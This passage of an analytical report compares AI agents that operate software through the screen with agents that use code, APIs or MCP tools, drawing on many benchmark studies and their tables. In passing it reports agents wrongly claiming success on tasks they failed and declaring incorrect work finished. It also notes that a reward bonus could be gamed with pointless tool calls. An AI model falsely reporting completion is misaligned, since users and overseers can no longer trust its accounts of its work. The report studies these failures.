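| Difficulty | People | Opus 4.5 with code | Opus 4.5 at the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 tasks | 80% | 62% | 45% |
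| Easy (51) | 88% | 80% | 56% |
| Medium (39) | 78% | 63% | 38% |
| Hard (30) | 68% | 30% | 35% |

The screen's lead on the hard tasks is weak evidence because there are only 30 of them, and each agent's success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 7 points. With partial credit, the agent with code averaged 0.61 on hard tasks, compared with 0.48 for the agent at the screen, though it didn't fully complete them any more often.

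The other 17-point gap, over all the tasks, has a different weakness. Gandhi and colleagues limited the screen agent to 30 steps, and on hard tasks it used 25.5 on average, so it must sometimes have run out. They also warned the agent with code about common mistakes, such as counting slides from zero, and required it to check the finished file against every part of the request and repair mistakes up to three times. The screen agents ran with their developers' settings. Agents in the other two studies often stopped without checking their work, so I expect the instruction to check and repair alone accounts for part of the gap.

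The choice of tasks could have favoured either side. A screen agent proposed the candidate tasks while exploring the files, which presumably led it to tasks that are easy to do through PowerPoint's menus. But it was told to propose only tasks that could be graded automatically, largely by a script that reads the file. This could have favoured programs, because a script can often edit the parts of a file that it can read.

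The agent with code failed some tasks that at least one screen agent completed, including applying a new design theme while keeping the greenish backgrounds and inserting a PowerPoint SmartArt diagram to show an accounting equation. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to features that programmatic tools for presentations support poorly. Running all 120 tasks at the screen with Opus 4.5 cost $54, or 45 cents a task. The paper reports no cost for the agent with code, so it doesn't show which approach was cheaper.

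*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) extends the comparison to the platforms companies use to run their operations. Its agents had only a terminal and a file system, and wrote code that called each platform's API. They matched or outperformed both agents that worked through a browser and agents with tools supplied through MCP. The researchers suggest that code and API calls suit language models because training data contains so much of both. They acknowledge that the tasks were simple. Each needed only a handful of API calls on a single platform, which is close to the best possible case for an API. They recommend terminal agents on the condition that the platform's API is expressive enough, and would keep a browser available for jobs that are easier to do on the page.

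*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* presents tools built on MCP as an added layer whose cost and overhead may be unnecessary. If agents do at least as well by calling the ordinary API underneath, then programmatic access helps them, but the layer designed specially for agents may not.

### Web shops with four ways in

Shopping offers a test of agent-native interfaces against ordinary web pages. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor or buying a graphics card. Each shop could be used in four ways:

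- The HTML agent clicked links and filled in forms on the shops' ordinary pages.
- The RAG agent searched an index of pages that a crawler had collected from all four shops. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that a search returns.)
- The MCP agent called search, cart and checkout functions that each shop had defined in its own way.
- The NLWeb agent sent each shop a question in plain English and received product data in a format common to all the shops.

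The researchers ran every agent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 57% | 241,000 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| RAG | 68% | 47,000 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 140,000 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 71,000 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

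(A second table in the same report averages the runs differently and gives 225,000 tokens and 281 seconds for the HTML agent. The ranking by tokens and cost is the same.)

A search task counts as "completed" only if the agent returned exactly the right list of products. On a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists, the HTML agent scored 0.67 and the others scored between 0.75 and 0.77.

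The HTML agent read the accessibility tree and received no images, because screenshots had lowered its scores in earlier tests. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that work from pixels.

A bigger problem for our purposes is that the agents used different search engines. The HTML agent used each shop's ordinary search box, while the RAG, MCP and NLWeb agents searched with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a search can match by meaning instead of exact words. Some of their advantage therefore comes from better search. A shop could put the same search behind the box that its human customers use, and the HTML agent might then do better without any new interface.

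The 15 cart and checkout tasks help separate the two because they depend less on search. Averaged across the four models, the HTML agent's completion rate on these tasks was 77 percent, compared with 80 to 82 percent for the other agents. With GPT-4.1, the HTML agent completed all 15, while the MCP agent completed 73 percent. With GPT-5, however, the HTML agent completed 67 percent and each of the others 93 percent. With so few tasks, one failure moves a single model's score by almost 7 points, so I wouldn't read much into any one of these numbers. But they don't suggest that filling in forms was a serious obstacle for the HTML agent in general.

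With GPT-5, the HTML agent was competitive on the harder searches. It completed 75 percent of those for the cheapest offer, compared with 65 to 72 percent for the other three agents. On vague requests, such as one for a compact keyboard suited to remote work, it completed 60 percent, compared with 74 percent for RAG, 53 percent for NLWeb and 47 percent for MCP. One possible reason is that an agent that can browse a shop learns more about its products than one that has to guess a good query.

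The RAG agent did better than the two agents with purpose-built interfaces. To search, it needed only shop pages that a crawler could read, though it used special functions to fill the cart and pay. The HTML agent cost roughly two to five times as much as the others and took about five times as long, a much larger gap than the difference in success.

### Why the results disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what counted as programmatic access:

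| Setting | What the agent without a screen could use | Same tasks? | Difference in success, with the model held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | Ready-made commands only | Yes | Screen ahead by 24 to 35 points |
| Engineering software | Any commands and scripts | No | Command line ahead by 8 and 19 points for the two strongest models |
| PowerPoint | Any code that edits the file | Yes | Code ahead by 17 points |
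| Web shops | A search index, MCP or NLWeb | Yes | Programs ahead of web pages by 5 to 11 points on average |

Agents did clearly better through the screen only when the alternative was a fixed set of commands that often lacked the function they needed. When agents could write their own code, they could work around a missing command, and they did better through programs. This pattern would be more convincing if a study had varied only whether agents could write code. The obvious experiment would be to rerun the 440 desktop tasks with free coding allowed, but none of these studies did so.

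API quality has a similar effect, which is easier to demonstrate because the desktop researchers changed only the commands. The resulting 21-point gain is larger than the difference between code and screen in the PowerPoint study. A study that compares "the API" with "the screen" therefore largely compares one particular API with one particular screen. A company that reads that screens beat commands, or the reverse, should first ask how much of its own software an agent can reach through commands.

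The kind of task matters too, but command-line agents can do better even on visual work. Even before the repairs, the best command-line agent in *GUI vs. CLI* scored 55 percent on visual design, compared with 47 percent for the best screen agent. Many of these tasks were diagrams, which supports Yang, Fan and Huang's point about structured files. Every command-line agent completed a four-page diagram of a software system. The screen agents all failed, and in the runs the paper describes, they ran out of steps with most of the pages incomplete.

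The result was reversed when agents had to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project. Every screen agent succeeded, and every command-line agent failed because the commands couldn't reliably create a track for labels. Adding chapter labels is a suitable job for a program, but Audacity's window for it was better designed than the commands. So some of the differences that seem to come from the task come from the API.

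A real difference between the interfaces is more likely on long jobs. A job with many similar parts takes many actions on a screen, each of which can go wrong, while a script can repeat the same step as often as necessary. This explanation fits the four-page diagram. It also fits the engineering tasks, where screen agents took about three times as many turns as command-line agents. It fits the PowerPoint results less well, because code had its largest lead there on easy and medium tasks.

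I think the evidence is fairly unfavourable to the success premise. When a model could write code and the software allowed it, the model usually completed more tasks than it did through the screen, often by 10 to 20 percentage points. These gaps come from imperfect comparisons and models of different generations, so they aren't a stable estimate. They also don't measure uplift, which could be larger because each route succeeded on tasks where the other failed.

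But the same results give little support to the idea that agents need interfaces of their own. The agents that did well mostly used existing scripting languages, file formats and APIs written for human programmers. Interfaces built for agents had mixed results. CLI-Anything's commands did worse than the screen until the researchers repaired them, MCP tools did no better than plain API calls on company platforms, and in the web shops both MCP and NLWeb did slightly worse than a search engine that read the ordinary pages. A defender of the argument could therefore concede that screens are not as good as code and still maintain that infrastructure designed for agents has added little to their success so far.

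## Whether better models close the difference

The results so far compare screens with code at a single point in time, and screen agents have improved quickly. Someone who believes the success premise can accept that agents now do better with code and still expect later models to close the gap. The most direct evidence comes from three generations of Claude, in which the gap shrank from one generation to the next, but only on one kind of task.

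### Where screen agents started

OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents on multi-step tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. Walker reports in *OSWorld 2026* that people completed 72.4 percent of the tasks and the best early agents about 12 percent. Some of the failures came from clicking, which Aggarwal and Welleck recall was so imprecise that developers drew labels over the buttons or had a second model find them.

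In 2024, agents did much better with APIs than by browsing. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites such as GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code. One agent browsed the sites, another wrote short Python scripts that called each site's API, and a hybrid agent could do both.

| Website | Browsing | API | Both |
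|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 12.8% | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Map | 20.2% | 45.4% | 45.9% |
| Shop | 10.2% | 25.1% | 25.7% |
| Shop administration | 22.0% | 20.3% | 41.2% |
| Reddit copy | 10.4% | 18.9% | 51.9% |
| Tasks across two sites | 10.4% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| All tasks | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |

In one task, the agents had to find how many changes a certain user had made to a project. The browsing agent opened the list of changes, scrolled past other people's entries and used up its 15 steps. The API agent fetched the list and counted the user's entries in three lines of code.

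The API agent's lead depended heavily on the site. On GitLab, whose API has 988 functions, the API agent scored more than three times as high as the browsing agent. On the shop's administration pages, where the API had no function for deleting reviews, the API agent did slightly worse than the browsing agent. The Reddit copy's API had only 18 functions at first. After Song and colleagues wrote 13 more, the API agent's score doubled from 9.4 to 18.9 percent. In a sample of 100 tasks, the APIs alone were sufficient for 50, and the agent completed 33 of those.

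The APIs added 24 points, and the hybrid agent could have done better. In one task, it had to find the email address of a project's most active contributor. It tried only browsing and failed, although one API call would have returned the answer.

Browsing cost about 10 cents a task, compared with $1.20 for the API agent and $1.40 for the hybrid agent, because the prompts for those two had to describe so many functions. Per completed task, browsing cost roughly 70 cents, compared with around $4 for the others. In the later web-shop study, however, browsing was the most expensive. Like the HTML agent in that study, GPT-4o browsed by reading accessibility trees, not screenshots.

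### Screen use in 2026

Screen agents have since come close to or passed the human baseline on OSWorld. *GPT-5.4 Can Use Your Computer. Now What?* reports a score of 75.0 percent for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Walker puts the leading agents lower, at about 66 percent in May 2026, so agents may not have overtaken people. Both figures are more than five times the starting point.

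Aggarwal and Welleck attribute much of this progress to training. Developers can get the position of each button from the software itself, so they could pair screenshots with the correct coordinates automatically and at scale. They also automated writing tasks, setting up the software and checking the outcome. This let them train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Models now write click coordinates as ordinary text, without labels or a helper model. Developers can repeat this process with more programs, which is a good reason to expect further improvement.

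Even an agent that scores near the human baseline could complete more tasks with infrastructure. If it completes 75 percent of tasks at the screen, infrastructure could add up to 25 percentage points.

Agents can also do well on OSWorld and badly on specialized software. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested a frontier computer-use agent on 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing electronics. The agent fully completed four tasks, all of which involved changing a single component in an existing diagram. It completed none of the 16 tasks that required a new diagram. It hit the step limit in 16 runs, and in five it declared an incorrect diagram finished. Snorkel AI sells data and environments for training agents, so it benefits from showing that agents need more of both. The sample is also small, with 25 tasks in one program.

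### Three generations of Claude in a code editor

To see whether the gap is closing, we need to compare several generations of a model on the same tasks, with and without tools. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) makes this comparison for software engineering. Agents worked in VSCode, a widely used code editor, on 300 tasks of 15 types, with at most 20 steps per task. Some agents had only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Others could also edit files directly and run commands. Because the agents with tools still had the screen, the difference in results is close to uplift as defined earlier, although these agents received screenshots only on request.

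Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.0 came out within seven months. They scored 10.5, 17.7 and 22.3 percent with the screen alone, and 45.5, 49.4 and 50.7 percent with the two tools. The gap fell from 35 to 28 points, and Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that continued progress may eventually close it.

A breakdown by type of task is less encouraging. The table shows how many points each model gained from the tools:

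| Kind of task | Sonnet 3.5 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing code | 37.2 | 40.1 | 39.2 |
| Writing code from images and data files | 46.8 | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Specialized work, such as theorem proving | 38.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 |
| Editor settings and other general work | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |
| All tasks | 35.0 | 31.7 | 28.4 |

(The paper's text gives the last gap as 27.8 points because it uses a slightly higher screen score.)

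Nearly all of the narrowing came from tasks with images and data files, such as reproducing a web page or a chart from a picture. To do these well, the agent has to look at its work. Even agents with tools used the screen for 87.5 percent of their actions when copying web pages. On ordinary coding, the largest group of tasks, the gap grew by two points.

Results on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, suggest why coding through the screen remained so hard. Agents completed all of the exercises when they could edit files directly, but only 25 percent through the screen. The models could write the functions, but they often failed to edit the file correctly with a mouse and keyboard. In another task, an agent that had to change the column at which lines wrap typed the number 50 into the search bar instead of the setting. Sonnet 4.0 misread the screen or acted on the wrong part of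 it at least once in 95 percent of its runs.

Three models are too few to forecast when the gap will close, though extending the overall trend in a straight line puts it around the end of 2027. The step limit also makes the trend harder to interpret. Scores with tools barely rose after Sonnet 3.7, possibly because the agents ran out of steps. A higher limit might widen the gap again by helping those agents, or it might help the screen agents more, since clicking through menus uses up steps quickly. In the engineering benchmark, which tested other software, the gap remained even with the newer models Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

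Better models should be able to close at least part of the gap, because some tools only make existing functions easier to use. Aggarwal and Welleck wrote extra functions for jobs an agent could already do by clicking, such as previewing a web page or listing the contents of a project. These functions raised the score for copying web pages from 48.1 percent with the two basic tools to 79.5 percent, and for copying charts from 25.3 to 61.6 percent. A model that knew the editor better might not need them. When the researchers told Claude to use the editor's own commands for renaming and moving code, its success on tasks that reorganize a project rose from 25 to 75 percent.

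### Equal scores on screens built for agents

The later comparison by Aggarwal and Welleck, which put the two interfaces within four points of each other, used a subset of tasks from each of the four competitions:

| Task | API | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Follow directions through a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Reach a destination by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark part of an object in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
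| Mark moving objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

Agents using the screen scored 0.6 points lower on average than agents calling functions. Both agents in each comparison used the same model, instructions and underlying operations, so this isolates the effect of clicking a button instead of calling a function better than the studies in the previous section do. The effect appears to be small. The models came from Google's Flash line, so the result doesn't depend on the most capable models available.

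The main weakness, again, is that Aggarwal and Welleck built the screens for the agent. Each program did one job and gave the agent visible controls or keyboard shortcuts for the operations it needed. The agent could adjust how far each step moved it through a building, or jump to useful camera positions in a 3D scan. Ordinary software often spreads its functions across crowded menus and windows, and much of the difficulty of using it is finding them. The comparison therefore shows that agents may not need text calls if they have a well-designed screen, which is a much weaker claim than the success premise.

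An API also helps less with these tasks than with office work. The agent has to look at a scene to recognize a doorway or a drawer handle whichever interface it uses, and a short script can't do this for it. The gap in *Programming with Pixels* likewise narrowed on tasks that involve writing code from images. A more demanding test would use tasks such as correcting 500 rows of a table, where a program can replace most of the looking and clicking.

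The results table also gives only one score per interface for each competition, so we can't tell from it whether the gap shrank from one generation of models to the next. For ordinary software, Aggarwal and Welleck rely on NeoCognition's ApprenticeBench, where they say the strongest agents did at least as well through screens as through APIs. NeoCognition, founded by researchers from an AI agent lab at Ohio State University, raised $40 million to develop agents that learn specialized work on the job (NeoCognition, 2026).

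If the ApprenticeBench result holds up, it is the best evidence for the success premise in ordinary software. But Aggarwal and Welleck report it in one sentence, without scores or a description of the APIs. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the two routes score equally because the screen agent is very good or because the API is incomplete. Both routes could also be failing often.

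### Whether weaker models gain more

If infrastructure matters less as models improve, we might expect the weakest models to gain the most from it. We can check this against Aggarwal and Welleck's tests of eight models in the code editor, with and without the two tools. The last column below, calculated from their scores, shows how much the tools multiplied each model's odds of success (successes per failure).

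| Model | Screen alone | Screen and tools | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.1% | 8.9% | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7% | 17.8% | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.8% | 11.0% | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.5% | 18.8% | 15.3 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 32.6% | 27.3 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.5% | 45.5% | 35.0 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17.7% | 49.4% | 31.7 | 4.5 |
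| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 22.3% | 50.7% | 28.4 | 3.6 |

The weakest models gained the fewest points. This makes sense, because a model that can't work out how to fix a bug benefits little from an easier way to edit the file. The gain peaked with Sonnet 3.5 and then fell as newer models became better at using the screen.

The pattern is somewhat different when gains are measured in odds. Sonnet 3.5's odds rose about sevenfold, from 0.12 to 0.83, and most of the weaker models had a similar increase. Only the two newest models clearly gained less. The lowest scores correspond to only a few tasks out of 300, so the differences among the weakest models mean little. But neither measure shows that weaker models consistently gain more.

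Still, tools that let a model edit files and run commands clearly lower the ability it needs for these tasks. GPT-4o scored 32.6 percent with tools, while the much stronger Sonnet 4.0 scored 22.3 percent with the screen alone. Sonnet 3.5, although seven months older, scored about twice as high with tools as Sonnet 4.0 did without them.

A model that is weaker at operating a screen is not necessarily weaker at other tasks. Qwen3-VL-30B, a newer model trained on user interfaces, scored 7.7 percent with the screen alone, while the larger but older Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 1.8 percent. A model like DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did well in the engineering benchmark only on the command line, has plenty of general ability but needs programmatic access to apply it.

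### Why longer jobs can reopen the gap

Even if agents become equally successful through both interfaces on one benchmark, the gap may return on longer jobs. Suppose that a job takes 10 API calls or 30 screen actions, roughly the ratio of turns in the engineering benchmark. If each action is right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time through the API and 74 percent at the screen:

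```
API:     0.99^10 ≈ 0.90
screen:  0.99^30 ≈ 0.74
```

A better model that gets 99.9 percent of actions right succeeds 99 percent of the time through the API and 97 percent at the screen, so the gap almost disappears. But if people then give it jobs ten times as long, its success rates fall back to 90 and 74 percent. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the gap widens less than these figures suggest. It would still widen unless agents corrected nearly all of their mistakes or people stopped giving better agents longer jobs.

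Results for *StateAct*, a system that gives agents a program's internal state before they turn to pixels, are consistent with this. *StateAct* reports raising the score of a 31-billion-parameter model from 66.9 to 81.1 on OSWorld-Verified and from 7.6 to 43.2 on OSWorld 2.0. Snorkel AI (2026), which supports the newer benchmark, describes it as 108 long workflows in web environments and professional desktop applications. The gain was about 14 points on the shorter tasks and 36 on the longer ones.

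These figures come from the system's own developers and may include credit for unfinished work, so a score of 43.2 doesn't necessarily mean the agent completed 43 percent of the workflows. The developers also attribute the improvement to better planning over hundreds of steps, so access to the program's state explains only part of it.

With StateAct, the 31-billion-parameter model also scored higher on OSWorld-Verified than the 75.0 percent reported for GPT-5.4, although the two results come from different set-ups. The strongest future agents may well complete short jobs without infrastructure. But people will also use smaller and cheaper models, and infrastructure can let those models do work that would otherwise require a stronger model.

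## What tools add to an agent that can already use the screen

Most of the experiments described so far replaced the screen with programmatic access. The ones below add tools to an agent that can still use the screen, so they come closer to measuring uplift. In the code editor, two basic tools raised even the newest tested model's score by 28 points. On everyday desktop software the gains are usually much smaller, and some agents do worse with tools.

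### An early test with one Claude model

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 tasks for ten open-source applications, including VS Code, Blender and the flashcard program Anki. Because the source code was available, the verifiers could detect events inside each program, such as a debugger stopping at the right line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, had five minutes per attempt.

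| Steps a person needs | Screen | MCP tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 (73 tasks) | 90.4% | 63.0% | 90.4% |
| 5 to 10 (83 tasks) | 72.3% | 51.8% | 74.7% |
| More than 10 (45 tasks) | 35.6% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| All 201 tasks | 70.7% | 53.2% | 75.1% |

Adding MCP tools to the screen agent raised its score by 4.5 points, while replacing the screen with the tools lowered it by 17. About half of the MCP-only agent's failures happened because the tools lacked a needed function, and the hybrid agent, which had both, could use the screen in those cases. The 4.5-point gain amounts to about nine tasks, seven of them among the 45 longest. Part of the gain came from speed, since the time limit caused 19 percent of the screen agent's failures and only 2 percent of the hybrid agent's.

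The "screen" agent could also run shell commands, so it was a hybrid agent in this report's terms. MCP tools added 4.5 points to an agent that already had both the screen and commands, and they might have added more to a screen-only agent. The model is also several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Tools for the OSWorld benchmark

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave seven agents the same set of tools for the OSWorld desktop tasks. To make the tools, they had OpenAI's o3 try to solve every task by writing code, kept the code that worked, and had o3 package it as 72 tools. They took another 192 from existing MCP servers. At least two reviewers then inspected each candidate and removed duplicates and tools that fitted only one task. This left 158 tools for seven applications, including 25 distractors.

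Building tools from solutions to the test's own tasks gives the tools an advantage, much as repairing the commands did in *GUI vs. CLI*, though here the reviewers removed the most obvious cases. They judged that 250 of the 361 tasks would take fewer steps with at least one of the tools. Installing an extension in VS Code, for example, takes one tool call instead of at least four actions on the screen.

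The table gives averages over three runs, with at most 50 steps per task. Agent-S2.5 combines o3 with a second model that finds things on the screen.

| Agent | Screen alone | Screen and tools | Gain in points | Average steps, screen alone | Average steps, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 12.4 | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 13.9 | 40.3 | 29.7 |
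| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 0.9 | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 5.3 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 4.4 | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 3.2 | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 2.4 | 20.2 | 17.0 |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, strong general models that were poor at operating a screen, gained the most from tools. Agents that were already good at it gained two to five points. Tools helped the two best agents more when the step limit was tighter. With only 15 steps per task, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 5.1 points and Agent-S2.5 gained 5.4, so tools help partly by letting agents finish before they run out of steps.

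Gains of two or three points are weak evidence here, because shuffling the order of the tool descriptions alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 15 steps from 20.5 to 22.7 percent. Qwen3-VL gained slightly more on the tasks that no tool would shorten (5.8 points) than on the others (5.1). Jia and colleagues suggest that a tool can make a task easier without making it shorter, but chance or the changed prompt could also explain the gain on those tasks.

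The most quoted number from this benchmark is a "tool invocation rate" of 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, the highest of any agent. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Screenshots or Tools?*, describe it as the share of tasks on which strong models call tools. The formula measures something else:

```
rate = (tool-friendly tasks completed with a tool
        + other tasks completed without one) / all tasks
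```

Failed tasks count against the rate whatever the agent did, so the rate can never exceed the success rate, which was 43.3 percent. Claude used a tool in about 83 percent of the tool-friendly tasks it completed. The 36.3 percent rate is therefore poor evidence that Claude ignored its tools. Jia and colleagues also find that agents with a higher rate succeed more often, but the formula partly guarantees that.

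### The same tools, with losses instead of gains

In *ToolCUA*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark and found that tools lowered the scores of all five existing models they compared. The loss ranged from 0.8 points for the small Qwen3-VL-8B to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fell from 61.9 to 48.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which gained 3.2 points in the earlier study, lost 4.2 in this one.

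The two papers report similar scores for Claude Sonnet 4 with tools, 43.3 and 43.5 percent, but its screen-only score is 40.1 percent in the first and 47.7 in the second. Jia and colleagues ran every model through one common agent program and warn that this may shift some models' scores. Hu and colleagues left out tasks that are impossible to complete, which also changes the averages. If a model does better in a program suited to it, and only its screen-only score comes from that program, tools will appear to lower its performance. It is therefore unclear whether tools helped or hurt Claude Sonnet 4, and the larger loss for Sonnet 4.5 may also be partly due to the set-up.

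### How tools can lower success

An agent that always chose perfectly when to use tools would never do worse with them, because it could ignore them. Fan and colleagues studied why real agents can do worse. They ran two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B five times each on 309 OSWorld tasks, with the same tools and the same surrounding program. The "Thinking" version writes out its reasoning before acting, and the "Instruct" version doesn't. The tools raised the Thinking model's success rate from 30.5 to 34.5 percent and lowered the Instruct model's from 25.4 to 19.5 percent.

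The Instruct model never used the spreadsheet tools, and its success rate on spreadsheet tasks fell from 17.0 to 7.2 percent. It called nonexistent tools 97 times, though nearly always in the same two tasks. It also wrongly reported success on a third of all tasks, compared with 22 percent for the Thinking model. Fan and colleagues suspect that without written reasoning the model never evaluates whether a tool would help, but they call this an association because the two versions differ in other ways.

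Tools can do harm even when an agent doesn't call them. Judging by the results for individual programs, about half of the Instruct model's loss came from four programs in which it made no tool calls. In one of them, the image editor GIMP, its score fell from 57.7 to 34.6 percent. Nearly half of the Thinking model's gain came from the same four programs, where it made no calls either. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the altered prompt and to chance. A prompt that distracts the agent is a real drawback for anyone deciding whether to install tools. But because of these changes, neither the Thinking model's 4.0-point gain nor the Instruct model's 5.9-point loss measures how useful the tools themselves were.

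Long lists of tools make the distraction worse. Jia and colleagues normally showed an agent only the tools for the application it was using. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tool descriptions, its success rate fell from 20.5 to 15.5 percent, and it used tools less on the tasks where they would have helped. The lower rate was still twice its rate with the screen alone. Yan and colleagues suspected that long tool descriptions caused their hybrid agent to make mistakes that the screen agent avoided.

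An agent can also misjudge what a tool call did, because it may see only a message that the call succeeded. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a find-and-replace tool reported success when it had replaced nothing. A screenshot of the unchanged document might have exposed the failure, but screenshots use a lot of tokens, so developers have a reason to drop them. When the researchers kept the last two screenshots in the prompt instead of the last four, the Thinking model's score fell to 30.6 percent, and tools no longer gave it an advantage over using the screen alone.

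### Tools that agents leave unused

Fan and colleagues' count of tool calls includes failed tasks, which the 36.3 percent figure leaves out. Their Thinking model called a tool on 55 of the 309 tasks, or 24 percent of the 230 that had a suitable tool. In the media player VLC, 16 of the 17 tasks had a suitable tool, but the model never used one.

Tools can therefore be more useful than a small uplift suggests. Suppose tools would let an agent complete 40 tasks that it fails using only the screen, but it tries the tools on only ten of them. It gains at most ten tasks, and if the longer prompt makes it fail five others, the measured uplift is at most five.

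Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get an agent to use its tools more often, adding a reward for each new tool call that ran without error. Within 23 training steps, the model went from using a tool on 3 percent of spreadsheet tasks to 33 percent, but its success on tasks outside the training set didn't change. With the tools that need the most careful settings, nearly every call ran, but none did what the task required (0 of 23 for find-and-replace with search patterns, and 0 of 16 for converting file formats).

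Fan and colleagues conclude that the model needs examples of tools used correctly, but the tools are also partly at fault. If a find-and-replace function returned "0 replacements", even a mediocre agent would have a reason to try again, and correcting the function's message is much cheaper than retraining a model.

### Uplift after training

*EE-MCP* (2026) treats choosing between a tool and the screen as a skill to be learned, because the better option depends on the application, the task and what has already happened. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to make this choice. Recordings of agents mixing clicks and tool calls are scarce, so the researchers started with existing recordings of screen use. For each stretch of clicking, a language model invented a tool that nobody had to build, such as one call that opens the language settings in Chrome. It also checked that the call's supposed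 effect matched the screenshot at the end of that stretch.

They then turned some of the calls back into clicks and removed those tools from the list, so that the examples also taught the model what to do when no tool is available. After learning from these examples, it practised on a real desktop with this reward:

```
reward = correct format + task success
         + 0.4 × appropriate tool use + 0.2 × short path
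```

The last two terms count only if the agent completes the task, and "appropriate" includes not using tools when they don't help. An agent therefore can't earn this reward by making pointless calls, which it could in principle do under Fan and colleagues' bonus.

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Screen alone | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.0% | 28.2% |
| Trained with the screen only | 42.1% | not reported |
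| Trained with both (ToolCUA) | 42.9% | 46.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize that ToolCUA scores about 66 percent higher than the untrained model. Most of that gain comes from training, since the model trained only on screens improved by 13 points without any tools. Tools slightly lowered the model's score before training and raised it by 3.9 points afterward. ToolCUA's advantage over the best screen-only training is 4.8 points. Tools also cut the trained agent's average from 19.4 steps to 14.9. On 107 tasks in Windows applications that it hadn't trained on, tools raised its score by 2.8 points, while they lowered the untrained model's by 1.2.

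The trained agent still used tools sparingly, in about a third of its successes on tool-friendly tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used them in 84 percent of its successes on those tasks, but apparently performed worse with tools available than without them. Frequent tool use is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses tools well.

Developers now train agents from the start to use both the screen and commands. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that can click or run a shell command at any step. Its practice tasks came from software tutorials on YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. The model scored 80.2 on OSWorld-Verified, but only 36.9 on the longer workflows of OSWorld 2.0. These scores show what a fairly small hybrid agent can do, but not how much of its performance comes from the commands and how much from the training.

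The measured uplift of about four points is still small. The evidence shows only that, on short desktop tasks, training turned a slight loss from tools into a modest gain. Advocates of tools can always say the agent needs more training, but that is as hard to refute as the claim that a "sufficiently capable" agent will need no tools.

### Reading program state before pixels

*StateAct* finds larger gains on long jobs, using ordinary code instead of a catalogue of tools. The Salesforce researchers point out that a spreadsheet cell displaying 1,240 may contain that number or a formula that produces it, and the two look identical in a screenshot. A few lines of Python can check which it is.

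Their main agent works on files and application data through commands and Python, without a mouse or keyboard. It delegates tasks that can only be done on screen, such as dragging an object or dismissing a dialog box, to a second agent. A third agent handles web pages, mostly through the pages' code. Before the job ends, a separate checker inspects the saved result without seeing the main agent's account of its work. In one run, the checker found that the calendar held only 8 of the 14 events the agent should have imported.

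On the 108 tasks of OSWorld 2.0, this system raised Claude Opus 4.8 from 20.6 to 26.9 percent of tasks fully completed, a difference of about seven tasks. With partial credit, the scores were:

| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 | Partial credit |
|---|---|
| Screenshots alone | 54.8% |
| Code, with no screen agent | 45.9% |
| Main agent operates the screen itself | 51.3% |
| Full system | 61.6% |

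The main agent called on the screen agent in only 28 tasks, but without any screen access the system did worse than an agent that used only screenshots. Evidently, a few steps that need the screen can determine whether a long job succeeds. More surprisingly, when the main agent could operate the screen directly (third row), it also scored lower than the screenshot-only agent. This fits the finding by Hu and colleagues that models choose badly between two kinds of action. Giving screen work to a specialized agent seems to reduce that problem.

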